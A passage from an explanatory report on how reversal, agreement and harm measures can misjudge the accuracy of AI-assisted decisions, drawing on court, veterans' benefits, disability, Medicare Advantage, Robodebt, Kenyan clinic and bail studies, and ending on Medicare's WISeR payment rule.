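- The appeal reviewer applies a different standard. The physician may have followed the plan's own criterion, while an outside reviewer follows Medicare's broader coverage rules.
- The rule changes between the two decisions, for example from three hours of therapy a day to two.
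- The question is debatable. Both physicians put the woman's chances at 65% but differ over whether that counts as "likely".
- The plan finds it cheaper to pay for the stay than to defend the refusal.

The appeal reviewer can also simply be wrong. Let *p* be the share of appealed decisions that were right, and *q* the probability that the appeal reviewer gets a case right, whatever the first decision was. For yes-or-no decisions:

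share of reversals that correct a mistake = (1 − *p*) × *q* ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *q* + *p* × (1 − *q*))

If 80% of appealed decisions were right and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, 100 appeals produce 18 corrections and 8 new mistakes, so 69% of reversals correct a mistake. If only half of the appealed decisions were right, the same reviewer makes 45 corrections and 5 new mistakes, so the share rises to 90%. A reversal is therefore better evidence of a mistake when people appeal mainly bad decisions. When the reviewer's accuracy equals the share of appealed decisions that were right, half of all reversals replace a right answer with a wrong one.

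### Mistakes that survive an appeal

Many appeal bodies defer to the first decider. American appeals courts generally leave a trial judge's finding of fact alone unless it is "clearly erroneous", so they may uphold a finding they would not have made. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, describe a trade-off for government agencies that check their own decisions. Less deference makes the check stricter but takes more work, and at the extreme the checkers replace the first decider's judgement with their own on questions where reasonable people differ.

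A narrow scope of review has a similar effect. If an appeal body checks only whether a qualified physician signed the refusal and whether the letter went out on time, a refusal based on a misread rule will pass. It will also pass if the body considers only the points the patient raises and the patient doesn't know which rule the plan misread.

Mistakes may also survive an appeal because the reviewer sees the same AI output as the first physician. In the earlier example, physicians and AI were each right on 80% of files, and physicians adopted the AI's answer on three files in four. An appeal reviewer working without the AI would correct 80% of the first physician's mistakes. A reviewer who saw the same AI output and relied on it as heavily would correct only 35%, because most of those mistakes came from the AI. If every decision were appealed, the reversal rate would be 32% without the AI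 and 14% with it. A plan could therefore more than halve its reversal rate by adding the AI's output to the appeal file, even if its first decisions were no better.

### The grounds of 491 court reversals

Newman, who had been both a trial judge and an appeals judge, argued that the national reversal rate in the federal appeals courts, then about 14%, was not evidence of the quality of either group. Both might be doing well if trial judges were being reversed only in close cases. Newman was replying to a trial judge at a workshop for judges who thought the rate showed that something was seriously wrong, because either trial judges were making too many errors or appeals judges were reversing too many decisions that contained none.

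He wanted to know the grounds of the reversals. As a trial judge, he would have been embarrassed to lose an appeal because he had left out a required instruction to the jury. Losing one over an ambiguous new statute would not have troubled him, since someone has to settle such questions and the appeals court has the last word. So he sorted his own court's 491 reversals by ground. Grouped a little further, they look like this:

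| Ground of reversal | Number |
|---|---|
| Meaning of a statute, the Constitution, sentencing guidelines, a contract or court settlement, or state law | 170 |
| Judge ended the case too early, by ruling without a trial (58) or dismissing the complaint (18) | 76 |
| Judge left out findings that the appeals court needed | 59 |
| Weight of the evidence, findings of fact or amount of damages | 36 |
| Instructions to the jury (14) or rulings on what evidence to admit (9) | 23 |
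| Prisoners' challenges to detention, penalties for misconduct in litigation, and officials' immunity | 34 |
| Other, covering a wide range of legal issues | 103 |

The numbers add up to slightly more than 491, so they are best read as approximate. The appeals court rejected a particular finding of fact as clearly erroneous in only seven reversals. Newman concluded that the overwhelming majority of reversals came from disagreements over reasonably debatable points of law.

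Newman judged the legal questions that dominate the table to be debatable, but the table itself does not show this. He had taken part in nearly a quarter of the reversals and admitted that he was not an unbiased witness. He also conceded that some of the 58 rulings made without a trial were avoidable errors. Still, he thought judges were right to end a few cases slightly too readily, because many losing parties accept a persuasive opinion, which spares the courts both a trial and an appeal. He noted that finding out whether judges do this too often would require examining the rulings that nobody appealed.

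The small number of factual reversals is also weaker evidence of accurate fact-finding than it looks. Appeals courts defer to trial judges on facts but decide questions of law afresh, so factual mistakes are more likely than legal ones to survive an appeal. If the court had reheard the witnesses, it would probably have reversed more findings by the same judges. In a health plan's reconsideration, the second reviewer looks at the medical facts again. The plan could therefore reverse many more decisions for factual mistakes than a court does, even if its physicians were as careful as the judges.

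### Decisions that passed review and failed in court

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who dispute a decision on their benefits, usually disability compensation. A veteran who loses there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. To measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back, the Board had a team of attorneys check a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the Board judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

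The team checked a random selection of drafts, so the other cases show what would have happened without a check. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this random selection to test the programme on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back.

Meanwhile the Board reported accuracy rates of 91% to 95%, including 94% for 2018. Two of the researchers describe the gap in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*. The Board's attorneys flagged inadequate reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court reversed them or sent them back about three-quarters of the time.

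The comparison of identical decisions shows that the Board and the court mostly found fault with different decisions, even though their overall figures appear compatible. Board officials say that veterans appeal fewer than 8% of decisions. If the court returns 80% of those, about 6% of all decisions come back, which would fit an accuracy rate of 94%. The 92% of decisions that nobody appeals also include many in the veteran's favour.

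The researchers attribute the gap to the programme's two conflicting aims. Every error the attorneys flagged for correction also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board presented to Congress. Ho and colleagues therefore consider the lack of effect "likely by design". In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues go further and conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames, who had run the review office, told Stanford News (*Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, 2019) that its attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

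A later audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains how so many decisions could pass (Curda, 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*). The Board's reviewers looked only for errors they considered "undebatable", and both a majority of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. The judge could ignore the reviewers' advice, and the Board did not track whether anyone corrected the error before the decision went out. In 2022 the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under a new appeals system, for an accuracy rate of 91.9%. GAO could not verify the rates for 2019 and 2020 because the Board had lost the original data.

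Over the same period, the court sent back about 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons were that the Board had not adequately explained its findings. Board officials replied that "adequate" is subjective and that the court rarely finds the outcome wrong. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *Examining the VA Appeals Process* (2024), the Board's vice chairman, Kenneth Arnold, said that lawyers for the veteran and the department agree to send 78% of appeals back to the Board before any judge sees them, and that these agreements "operate like legal settlements". When the court's judges do rule, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse one or two dozen.

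However, court officials told Curda that such an agreement generally involves acknowledging that the department made a factual or legal error or needs more information, so it is more than a convenient way to close a case. But an unexplained refusal may still be the right result, so 80% is not the share of veterans the Board wrongly refused, just as 94% was not the share of decisions that would satisfy a court. The best evidence on wrong outcomes would be the share of returned cases in which the veteran eventually receives more money. Arnold said that relatively few do, but his opening statement gave no figure.

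GAO also recommended that the Board study how consistently its judges decide cases. The Board refused, arguing that judges must be independent and that cases differ. It accepted the other three recommendations, at least in principle. By late 2024 it had involved more than one official in calculating the accuracy rate and required judges to answer the reviewers in writing. GAO's web page for tracking progress, *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), still listed all four recommendations as open.

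### One set of disability claims, three standards

The dispute over veterans' claims is partly about what counts as an error. The Social Security Administration had already measured how much the choice of standard matters, in a review of disability claims that Congress ordered in 1980. At the time, people whom a state agency had refused twice could ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who worked for the Social Security Administration but decided independently. These judges were approving 58% of the cases they closed, up from 42% in 1970, and Congress wanted to know why.

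The Social Security Administration's *The Bellmon Report* (1982) describes a review in which two other offices re-decided 3,600 of the judges' recent cases without knowing the judges' decisions. The judges had approved 64% of the claims. The Appeals Council, which applied the same rules as the judges, approved 48%. The Office of Assessment, which applied the state agencies' rules, approved 13%.

State agencies had to follow a detailed manual that did not bind the judges. For example, judges could approve a claim because the person could not manage even sedentary work, or because the person had severe pain combined with another significant impairment. Judges approved claims on those two grounds in 23% of all their cases, but the manual included neither as a separate ground. Judges also tended to accept the opinion of the claimant's own doctor, while the state agencies relied on a government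 physician who had only read the file.

Different rules can't explain why the Appeals Council and the judges disagreed. The council refused 37% of the claims that judges had approved and approved 21% of those the judges had refused. By these figures, the two agreed on 69% of claims, with a kappa of 0.38, the same kappa as for judges and juries in the newer criminal trials. Approval rates also varied among judges, with a median of 77% in the third who approved the most claims and 47% in the third who approved the fewest. The council approved about half of the claims from each group, which suggests that the difference came more from the judges than from the claims.

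The review then removed information step by step from 1,000 of the cases and had new groups of judges decide them:

| What the deciders used | Approved |
|---|---|
| Judges with the full record, after seeing the claimant | 63% |
| Other judges, with nothing from the claimant's appearance | 46% |
| Other judges, also without evidence added after the state agency's last refusal | 31% |
| Office of Assessment, with the same reduced files and the state agencies' rules | 12% |

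State agencies had refused all of these people, so each approval by a judge was a reversal. Reading the table from the bottom up gives a rough breakdown of the 63% reversal rate. About 12 points came from refusals that were wrong under the state agencies' own rules, on the evidence they had. Different rules, or different ways of applying them, added 19 points, new evidence added 15, and the claimant's appearance before the judge added 17. A state agency that treated the 63% as its error rate on these claims would have overstated its errors about fivefold by its own standard.

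The breakdown is approximate. Judges in the later rounds knew their answers would not affect anyone's benefits, which may have changed how they decided. The size of each part also depends on who weighs the evidence, because the same new documents raised approvals by 15 points among judges but by only 3 under the state agencies' rules. If the manual was stricter than the law allowed, many more of the refusals were wrong, though the error was in the manual, not in how staff applied it.

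The agency decided to apply one set of standards to everyone, based on the state agencies' rules. This would probably reduce reversals even if the state agencies kept deciding every claim as before. The agency also began a continuing review of judges' decisions, which at first checked only approvals by the judges and offices that approved the most. That design could correct wrong approvals, but claimants had to appeal to get wrong refusals corrected. According to Ho and colleagues, lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the programme.

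### Explaining the overturned insurance denials

The same method could help determine why Medicare Advantage insurers overturn most appealed denials, including 95% of those for nursing facilities. The denials may have been wrong, as LeadingAge argues. They may have been reasonable given incomplete files, and the missing records arrived only on appeal. Or insurers may have reversed defensible denials to protect their star ratings, as KFF suggests.

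A health plan could test these explanations by taking 100 overturned denials and removing every document that arrived after the first decision. If independent experts approve the care based on the remaining documents, the denial was wrong. If they approve it only after seeing the later documents, the original file was incomplete. If they would refuse the care with the full file, the plan probably conceded a sound denial.

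An insurer may still be at fault when the file was incomplete. The hospital may have forgotten to send a therapy note, but the insurer may also have failed to ask for it. Or the insurer may have refused the request over a missing document that it did not need. The inspector general's 2022 report found cases in which insurers did this.

The explanation based on concessions depends on how much a loss at independent review costs the plan. Suppose a nursing facility stay costs $16,000 and defending a denial costs $1,000 in staff time. If only those sums matter, the plan should defend any denial with more than a 6% chance of being upheld. It would concede only the denials it was almost certain to lose, so its reversals would be good evidence that those denials were wrong. But if each loss also costs the plan $16,000 through its star rating, the break-even chance rises to 53%. The plan would then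 concede many denials that an independent reviewer might well have upheld, and a 95% reversal rate would be much weaker evidence of wrong denials. Only the plan knows the real cost of a loss, so outsiders cannot easily tell which case applies.

### A coding scheme for reversals

An organisation can avoid much of this guesswork by recording a cause for every reversal. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, distinguishes misapplied legal standards, inconsistent decisions, procedural violations and barriers to participation. Reversals can reveal the first three, but not barriers that prevent people from appealing, because without an appeal there is no reversal to record.

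For AI-assisted decisions, the scheme also has to separate the AI's mistakes from the person's. The coder first asks whether an expert would have made the same decision, given the file and the rule as they stood that day. If the expert would have decided differently, the coder checks whether the mistake appears in the AI's output. If the expert would have decided the same way, the coder looks for what changed before the appeal. If several experts disagree with each other, the coder attributes the reversal to the rule.

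The last column applies the scheme to the 65 reversals from the plan's invented quarter of 100 appeals:

| Cause of the reversal | Counts against | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| The AI missed or misread something on file, or misapplied the rule, and the physician followed it | The AI and the physician | 12 |
| The physician made the mistake, and the AI was right or gave no advice | The physician | 8 |
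| Evidence existed at the time but was not on file | The file | 15 |
| New evidence shows that the patient's condition changed later | Nobody | 6 |
| Experts disagree about what the rule means | The rule | 7 |
| The appeal body used a different standard | The rule | 2 |
| The rule changed after the decision | Nobody | 2 |
| The plan conceded, settled or missed a deadline without judging the case | Unknown | 13 |

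At least 20 of the 65 reversals, or 31%, corrected a mistake that an expert could have found in the original file. If all 13 unknown cases were also mistakes, the figure would be 33, or 51%. The plan can narrow that range by sending the 13 files to experts. The table leaves out remands for a better explanation. Those remands show a fault by whoever wrote the explanation, which may be the AI, but they don't yet show that the outcome was wrong.

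Some cases fit more than one row. The woman with the broken hip won because of the physiotherapist's letter. If she was already managing two sessions a day when the plan refused the stay, the file was incomplete, and if she improved afterwards, nobody was at fault. But the AI can also be criticized for recommending "criteria not met" when it found no statement about how much therapy she could manage. "Information missing" would have been accurate and might have led the physician to call the hospital.

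Because of such cases, two people should separately code a sample of reversals and report how often they agree. As in the audit of uncontested denials, they should not know the result of any appeal, so the sample should also include some denials that the plan upheld.

The codes matter because each cause needs a different remedy. The plan could prevent up to 15 of the 65 reversals by asking hospitals for missing therapy notes before it refuses a stay, although this would not make its AI or its physicians any better at reading a file. Replacing the AI would not help those 15 patients if the new system worked from the same incomplete records.

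## What the rates leave out about harm

Two systems can have the same reversal and agreement rates but do very different amounts of harm, because both rates give every case the same weight. The plan's coding scheme, for example, counts each of its 65 reversals once, whether the patient waited two days for a walking frame or lost the ability to walk while waiting for rehabilitation.

### Adding up the harm

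An organisation can write the total harm from its decisions as a sum:

harm = sum over wrong decisions of (severity × duration) + losses from waiting for a first decision + losses from appealing

Severity is the loss per day, and duration is the number of days the loss lasts. To compare different losses, the organisation can score each day from 0, for no loss, to 1, for a day that is worth nothing to the patient, and add up the scores. Thirty days at 0.3 count as nine lost days. Health economists use a similar scale to compare treatments.

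Suppose an insurer runs two AI-assisted systems, one for scans and one for rehabilitation stays. Each handles 10,000 requests a year, takes a day to decide each one and denies 1,000. For each system, patients appeal 100 denials and win 80 of those appeals, so the reversal rates match whichever denominator the insurer uses. Assume again that every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right.

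In the scan system, those 80 denials were the only wrong ones. An appeal delays the scan by three days, with a harm of 0.05 a day for worry and some pain. In the rehabilitation system, 400 denials were wrong, and 320 of those patients never appealed. The 80 who won their appeals waited 30 days, with a harm of 0.3 a day because they could not wash or dress without help. The other 320 had the same daily harm for six months. An appeal takes the patient's family half a day in either system.

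| | Scans | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 100 | 100 |
| Denials overturned | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong denials | 80 | 400 |
| Days lost to wrong denials that were overturned | 80 × 3 × 0.05 = 12 | 80 × 30 × 0.3 = 720 |
| Days lost to wrong denials that nobody appealed | 0 | 320 × 180 × 0.3 = 17,280 |
| Days lost waiting for the first decision | 10,000 × 1 × 0.05 = 500 | 10,000 × 1 × 0.3 = 3,000 |
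| Days lost to the work of appealing | 50 | 50 |
| Total days lost | 562 | 21,050 |

The rehabilitation system does about 37 times as much harm as the scan system, and more than four fifths of that harm falls on patients who never appealed. In the scan system, nearly nine tenths of the harm comes from the one-day wait, which also affects people whose requests the insurer approves. Faster decisions would help scan patients far more than ending wrong denials would.

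The weights are judgements, and others might choose differently. Halving the rehabilitation weight to 0.15 still leaves 10,550 lost days, so the ranking here does not depend on that weight. When two systems are closer, which one looks worse may depend on the weights, so the organisation should publish the result under several sets of weights.

Multiplying severity by duration also assumes that every day does the same harm. A patient with a broken hip may suffer little harm in the first two days in bed and much more in the second week, as the muscles weaken. If the patient is left with a permanent limp, the harm continues long after the plan has reversed its decision.

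### People who give up

The largest entry in the table comes from people who do not appear in the appeal figures. *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?* (Shryock, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey of 500 American adults who had needed prior authorization in the past two years, for themselves or a relative. Of the 273 who had faced a delay, a denial or a restriction on a medicine, 62% said they gave up on care. Among people who appealed, 47% won, 24% lost, and most of the others were still waiting.

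Penguin Ai, which sells prior authorization software to insurers and health care providers, commissioned the survey. As Shryock points out, the company did not explain in its release how it found the respondents. Of all 500 respondents, 48% said they gave up on care, but only 21% said they skipped it entirely, and 36% said they paid for it themselves. "Giving up" may have included dropping the request and getting the care another way. The percentages also imply that about 30% of the people who met no delay, denial or restriction gave up too. The survey is evidence that some people abandon care, but it cannot show how often a denial is the reason.

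The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* uses a better sample, weighted to represent Americans aged 19 to 64. The foundation asked privately insured adults about denials that they or a family member had received in the past year. Of those who reported a prior authorization denial, 41% said the denial delayed care and 28% said it made a health problem worse. Only about half of the people with any kind of denial appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference or doubted that they had the right to one.

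Those figures leave out people over 64, who make up most Medicare Advantage enrollees. They also depend on respondents' own views of whether a denial made their health worse. Some of their health problems would have worsened even if the insurer had approved the care, and few patients can tell whether a denial followed the plan's rules. The 28% is therefore not the share of people harmed by wrong denials.

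Doctors report more serious harm. In an American Medical Association survey, 26% of physicians said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event, such as hospitalisation, permanent impairment or death. The association campaigns for changes to prior authorization, and the physicians who answered have to do the paperwork, so both have an interest in the result. The 26% is also a share of physicians, not of patients. Suppose 100 physicians each have 300 patients who need authorization. If 26 of them have each seen one serious event, that is 26 events among 30,000 patients, or fewer than one in a thousand. If those 26 have each seen ten, it is nearly one in a hundred. The survey is good evidence that physicians believe serious harm occurs, but it gives little indication of how often.

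The same survey asked physicians why they don't appeal. Their reasons included doubting they would win and lacking staff time, and 49% said patient care can't wait, according to Shryock. If doctors don't appeal urgent cases, appeals will under-represent the patients whom delay harms most.

### Damage done before a reversal

An overturn rate of 95% does not show how long patients waited for a reversal, which may limit the harm from a wrong denial but cannot undo the delay. LeadingAge reports that in the inspector general's review of nursing facility requests, appeals took six days on average and 17% took ten days or more. At the rate calculated earlier, 216 appeals per 10,000 requests, patients would wait about 1,300 days in total, and about 37 of them would wait ten days or more.

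Many patients spend those days in a hospital bed. In *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, Henry quotes the inspector general's warning that extra days in hospital raise the risk of infections and falls. Patients with brain injuries who wait longer for a rehabilitation facility also tend to regain less function. The wait may not be the cause, because complications might both prolong it and limit recovery, whatever the insurer does. The Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, cites the inspector general on the distress of patients who do not know what will happen next.

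A plan can measure the harm from delay with little extra work because it already has the dates. It can count the days between the request and the start of care for every reversed denial, then report the median and the longest tenth of these waits. It should also report how many reversals led to no care. For example, if the plan approves a stay after the patient has gone home, the log records a reversal, but the patient gets nothing from it.

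### Wrong approvals

An approval can also harm the person who receives it. If a plan wrongly approves a back operation, the patient takes on the risks of surgery with little prospect of benefit. The Commonwealth Fund criticises how insurers use prior authorization but accepts that it can protect patients from care that might hurt them. Other wrong approvals harm other people. Members pay for an unnecessary rehabilitation stay through their premiums, the target of a threatening post suffers when a moderator leaves it up, and a wrongly released defendant may commit another crime.

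Counting errors and adding up harm can therefore lead to different priorities. In the earlier audit example, the plan made 440 wrong approvals and 353 wrong denials. A manager trying to reduce the number of errors would start with the approvals. But if a patient loses two days on average to a wrong approval and 50 to a wrong denial, the approvals account for 880 lost days and the denials for 17,650. The plan should keep losses to patients separate from losses to other members, because a single total would let savings on premiums cancel out a patient's lost mobility.

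### Errors concentrated in one group

HHS OIG found that insurers refused 40% of nursing facility requests from people who already lived in a nursing home and 11% of requests from everyone else. The overall refusal rate was 12%, which implies that residents made only about 3% of the requests. If insurers had refused residents at the same rate as everyone else, the overall rate would have been 11%, a difference too small to reveal the problem. LeadingAge had heard about such refusals from its members and asked the inspector general to look into them.

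A gap in refusals does not necessarily mean a gap in errors. According to LeadingAge, some insurers thought residents could appropriately return to their nursing home and receive intermittent skilled nursing there instead. That may have been right for some residents. The inspector general recommended that CMS find out why the gap exists but did not estimate how many refusals were wrong.

An audit could determine this. The next table shows the real refusal rates applied to 10,000 requests, assuming that half of the residents' denials were wrong. The total of 353 wrong denials is the same as in the earlier audit.

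| | Nursing home residents | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 340 | 9,660 | 10,000 |
| Denials | 136 | 1,064 | 1,200 |
| Wrong denials | 68 | 285 | 353 |
| Share of denials that were wrong | 50% | 27% | 29% |
| Share of requests wrongly denied | 20% | 3% | 3.5% |

In this example, a resident is nearly seven times as likely as anyone else to receive a wrong denial, but the plan's overall error rate is still 29%. A random audit of 200 denials would include only about 23 from residents, too few to measure their error rate to within 20 percentage points. The plan would have to audit extra denials from residents and weight the results. Reviewer agreement would not reveal the problem either if the physicians share a mistaken belief about what residents need.

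### Reversals during Robodebt

One mistaken rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people, while appeals correct a few cases at a time. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic instead of AI to look for overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, the software could spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from that. A student who earned A$13,000 in half a year of work and claimed benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those when they had no work.

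People could get a debt reduced by producing payslips, often years old. In a log of reversals, such a correction looks like a response to new evidence from the claimant. An expert using the coding scheme above would have classed the original decision as a mistake, because an average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge the ruling but kept using averages for other people. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same kind of debt were unlikely to hear of it. The government stopped using the method in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it promised to refund about A$720 million for some 470,000 debts.

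In a reversal rate, a ruling like Carney's counts as one corrected decision. Even if 1,000 people had won on the same ground, only about 0.2% of those debts would have been reversed, although the reasoning applied to every debt based on averages alone. The harm continued for another 32 months after the ruling. In its 2023 report, the royal commission into the scheme called it a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

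An organisation can guard against this by checking how many other decisions relied on the same rule or AI output after each reversal. It can then reopen those cases without waiting for the people affected to appeal.

### An AI tool in Kenyan clinics

A system may also reduce the errors that reviewers find without measurably affecting patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the clinician may ignore, and red for a serious concern the clinician must acknowledge. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 sites, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model runs the tool, paid for the study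 and took part in the analysis.

A panel of 108 physicians then rated the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main seven weeks of the study, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had the tool. The results imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%.

The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two physicians rated 1,387 of the visits, and kappa ranged from 0.22 for treatment errors to 0.29 for errors in ordering tests. Random disagreement can't easily explain the improvement, because it should affect both groups alike and make a real difference harder to see. A systematic difference in the length of the notes could explain part of it. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit and the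 others about 490. If two clinicians examined a patient equally carefully, the one who wrote more down would probably have looked better to raters who saw only the record.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit, but only about four in ten answered. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many common illnesses clear up within eight days whatever the clinician does, so the calls could not detect every kind of harm.

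Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to whether they had been treated correctly. When the raters judged a prescribed drug inappropriate, 7.9% of patients sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate drugs. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were responding to whether they felt their need for medicine had been met. A patient given an unnecessary antibiotic may leave satisfied, just as a patient is unlikely to appeal a wrong approval.

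A few errors can also matter more than all the others. In each group, one patient died after the software had generated red alerts. In the group without the tool, the software ran in the background and the clinician could not see its alerts. In the other group, it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. A count of errors weighs each of these cases the same as a missing detail in a patient's history.

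A later randomised trial of the same tool, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, made patients' outcomes the main test. Experts again rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the group without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the best estimate favoured the tool, at five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

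The two sets of results are compatible, because an error that a rater notices may never hurt anyone:

harm prevented = errors prevented × chance that such an error causes harm × loss when it does

In the first study, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have made the treatment fail, the tool would prevent three or four failures per 1,000 visits, too few for the trial to detect. Clinicians also did not always act on the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts in the trial and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%.

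### The outcome nobody sees

To measure harm directly, an organisation has to follow people after the decision. A health plan could record whether each patient, including those who never appealed, returned to hospital, died or was living at home six months later. But it would see only the result of the decision it made, not what would have happened had it decided differently.

Comparing approved patients with refused ones does not solve this. If physicians approve stays mainly for the frailest patients, those patients may do worse than the refused ones even if every stay helped.

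The comparison can be fairer when chance decides which physician reviews each request. Suppose the plan's software sends each request to whichever physician is free, so that two physicians receive similar patients. One denies 100 of 1,000 requests, and 150 of that physician's patients return to hospital within three months. The other denies 200 of 1,000, and 165 patients return. If the 100 extra denials caused the 15 extra returns, then, leaving sampling error aside, denial raises the risk of return by 15 percentage points for the patients on whom the two physicians differ.

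This conclusion requires three assumptions. The allocation must really be random, the physicians must affect patients only through these decisions, and the strict physician must refuse everyone the lenient one would refuse, plus some others.

David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found that the last assumption can fail. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), they studied how radiologists in American veterans' hospitals diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays, in settings where chance largely determined which radiologist read a patient's scan. They counted a case as missed if a patient left without the diagnosis but received it within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They should have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in how readily they diagnosed it.

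Chan and colleagues argue that radiologists who were less skilled at reading the images diagnosed pneumonia more readily because they regarded a missed case as worse than a false alarm. They estimate that differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in diagnoses, although this depends on their model of how radiologists weigh the two mistakes.

A health plan's strict physician may likewise be worse at reading files. That physician would deny some patients the lenient one would approve, but also approve some the lenient one would deny. The 15 extra returns to hospital would then partly reflect these swaps, so dividing them by the 100 extra denials would give the wrong answer.

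### Giving AI advice at random

Researchers who randomise the advice don't need to compare one decision-maker with another. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first arrests. The judge decided whether to release each person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the judge also saw an algorithm's recommendation.

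The judge can make two kinds of error. One is to release someone without a deposit who then misses a court date or commits a new crime, which the records reveal. The other is to demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, which nobody can observe. The researchers get around this with a comparison that works as follows, in invented numbers:

| Per 1,000 arrests | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
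|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, later misconduct | 150 | 140 |
| Signature bond, no misconduct | 600 | 620 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 240 |

The top row shows ten fewer visible errors. The middle row lets us infer the change in invisible errors. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would behave well on a signature bond. With the recommendation, 20 more of these people received one, so the judge must have wrongly demanded cash from 20 fewer. In total, errors fell by 30 per 1,000, although nobody knows how many errors either group contained.

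The method requires that cases be randomly assigned to come with or without a recommendation, and that every case could have fallen into either group. The arrested person must also not know whether the judge saw the recommendation. Otherwise the recommendation might change the person's behaviour directly, for example by making someone labelled high-risk more careful.

In the real data, the judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and 76% when the judge had, but the error rate did not change significantly. The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because its recommendations would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and presented the results as an illustration of their method. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews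 the wider research and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

Even this method counts errors instead of adding up harm. It can weight one kind of error more heavily. If wrongly demanding cash counts double, the improvement in the invented example is 10 + 2 × 20 = 50 points instead of 30. But the method does not measure what happens to people who cannot pay, such as losing a job while in jail.

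A health plan that randomly withholds its AI's advice on some requests could compare the health of patients with and without the advice, without having to label any decision wrong. This would take many patients. Suppose the advice changes the decision on 5% of requests, and each change raises the chance of a return to hospital by 20 percentage points. The overall rate would then rise by one point, say from 15% to 16%, and the plan would need about 20,000 requests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Rarer outcomes would require even more, and Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which a trial like theirs would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences. A smaller plan could pool its results with others or run the comparison only on requests where a changed decision is likely to matter more, such as rehabilitation stays.

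## What happens when pay or supervision depends on the rates

When pay or a contract depends on a rate, the people it measures have a reason to change the rate, and making better decisions may not be the easiest way to do that. Medicare has used such an arrangement since January 2026 in a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model.

Doctors in traditional Medicare have rarely needed approval before treating a patient. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, they now either request approval for certain services or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. These are services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Six technology companies, one per state, use AI to review the requests, and a clinician must confirm each refusal.

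### The payment rule

The companies earn money from refusals that stand and nothing from approvals. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) calculates the payment for a refused request in four steps:

1. CMS sets a regional benchmark, which is Medicare's average spending on a visit that includes the service, usually over the previous 12 months.
2. It reduces the benchmark by a discount, the share of claims for that service that Medicare's contractors in the state had already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company did not cause those savings.
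3. It multiplies the result by 25%.
4. It multiplies again by a quality multiplier. This is 100% for a company that earned at least 85% of its quality points, 95% for one that earned 60% to 84%, and 90% for any lower score.

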